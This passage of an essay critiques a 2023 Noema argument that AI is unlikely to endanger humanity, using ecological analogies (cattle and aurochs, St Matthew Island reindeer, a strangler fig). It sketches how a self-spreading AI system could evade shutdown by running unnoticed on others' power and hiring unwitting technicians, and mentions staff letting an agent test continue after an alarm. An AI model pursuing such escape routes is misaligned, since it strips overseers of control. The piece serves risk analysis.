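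Attacks are best compared to predators and diseases. Humanity is numerous and widespread, like a continental species, so an attack that ruins many people would probably leave others out of reach. Institutions can be more like fish in a lake, with nowhere to escape. If every hospital in a country uses the same records system, one successful attack can reach them all, and only those able to work on paper could keep operating.

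### The argument that cooperation is likelier

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, use the ecology of extinction to argue that AI is extremely unlikely to wipe out humanity. When one species eliminates another, they write, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by altering its environment. They argue that none of these applies to AI as it stands:

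- People supply AI with its energy, raw materials, chips and networks, so it isn't competing with them for resources.
- AI can't physically hunt people, and could kill large numbers only if it had control of weapons of mass destruction, which governments can refuse to give it.
- AI's effect on the climate depends on people, who decide whether to build data centres and how to power them.

Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligent AI to recognise that it needs people and try to preserve them. They therefore think mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, is much more likely than competition. An AI system could do without people only if the whole economy ran automatically, from mining to chip-making. Each major step towards full automation would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

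The essay also rejects the idea that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. It notes that the spread of land plants in the Devonian period probably helped cause a mass extinction by changing the atmosphere. This example counts more against the second species argument than against a comparison with invasive species.

The claim that AI isn't competing for resources is less convincing. Wheat replaced the prairie even though people supply its land, water and fertiliser. When people give electricity or land to AI systems, others can't use it, even if the systems never sought it.

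The list of three routes is also too narrow. It leaves out disease, although the essay mentions biological weapons. It includes changes to the environment, but for AI the essay discusses only the climate. Invaders most often harm native species by changing the places they live in, such as by altering the soil or water. AI systems could similarly change the conditions people work in if companies reorganised markets and offices around software and left people unable to take part.

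Mutual need doesn't guarantee good treatment or protect everyone. People and cattle depend on each other, and there are now more than a billion cattle, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, went extinct in 1627. An AI system that needed electricians would have a reason to preserve them, but that reason wouldn't extend to translators.

A population may also destroy something it needs. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen they relied on in winter. Three years later, 42 were left. A superintelligent planner might avoid that mistake, but a population of simpler self-copying agents might repeat it.

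Checkpoints help only if people stop at them. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff received an alarm about their agents and let the test continue. Companies and governments that fear falling behind their rivals will also have a reason to automate the next step, even if they can see where the steps lead.

If all these replies are right, AI's present dependence on people is weaker protection than the essay suggests, particularly against outcomes short of extinction. It doesn't follow that extinction is likely.

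### Power, chips and repair

An AI population that lost human support would probably fail from lack of power or cooling long before it ran out of chips. A data centre without electricity stops as soon as its batteries and generators run out, which may take hours or days. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still be working after six and a half years.

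A self-spreading system that started its own copies would still run on machines that people power and repair, but people could keep it running without meaning to. Power companies don't check what each customer's computers are doing, and a system with money could hire technicians who didn't know what they were working for. Its dependence would give people control only if they could identify the system and cut it off without cutting off much else.

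Automation would also weaken this protection long before machines did all the work. Suppose AI's power plants, chip factories and data centres need ten million workers, and machines take over 95% of the work. AI would then need only half a million workers, plus the people who feed, train and care for them. These numbers are invented, but they show that a limit on displacement may protect only a small part of the population.

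The limit disappears only when machines can do every essential job. If they could do everything except repair high-voltage transformers, AI would still depend on the people who repair them. Progress in chip design or programming is therefore a poor guide to when AI could do without people. That depends on the last essential job to be automated, which is likely to involve physical work. Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023 that robotics was developing much more slowly than AI, and their argument weakens as that gap closes.

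A strangler fig starts life high in another tree, which holds it up to the light, and sends its roots down to the ground. Until the roots reach the soil and thicken, the fig falls if the tree does. After that it can stand alone, and it often outlives the tree.
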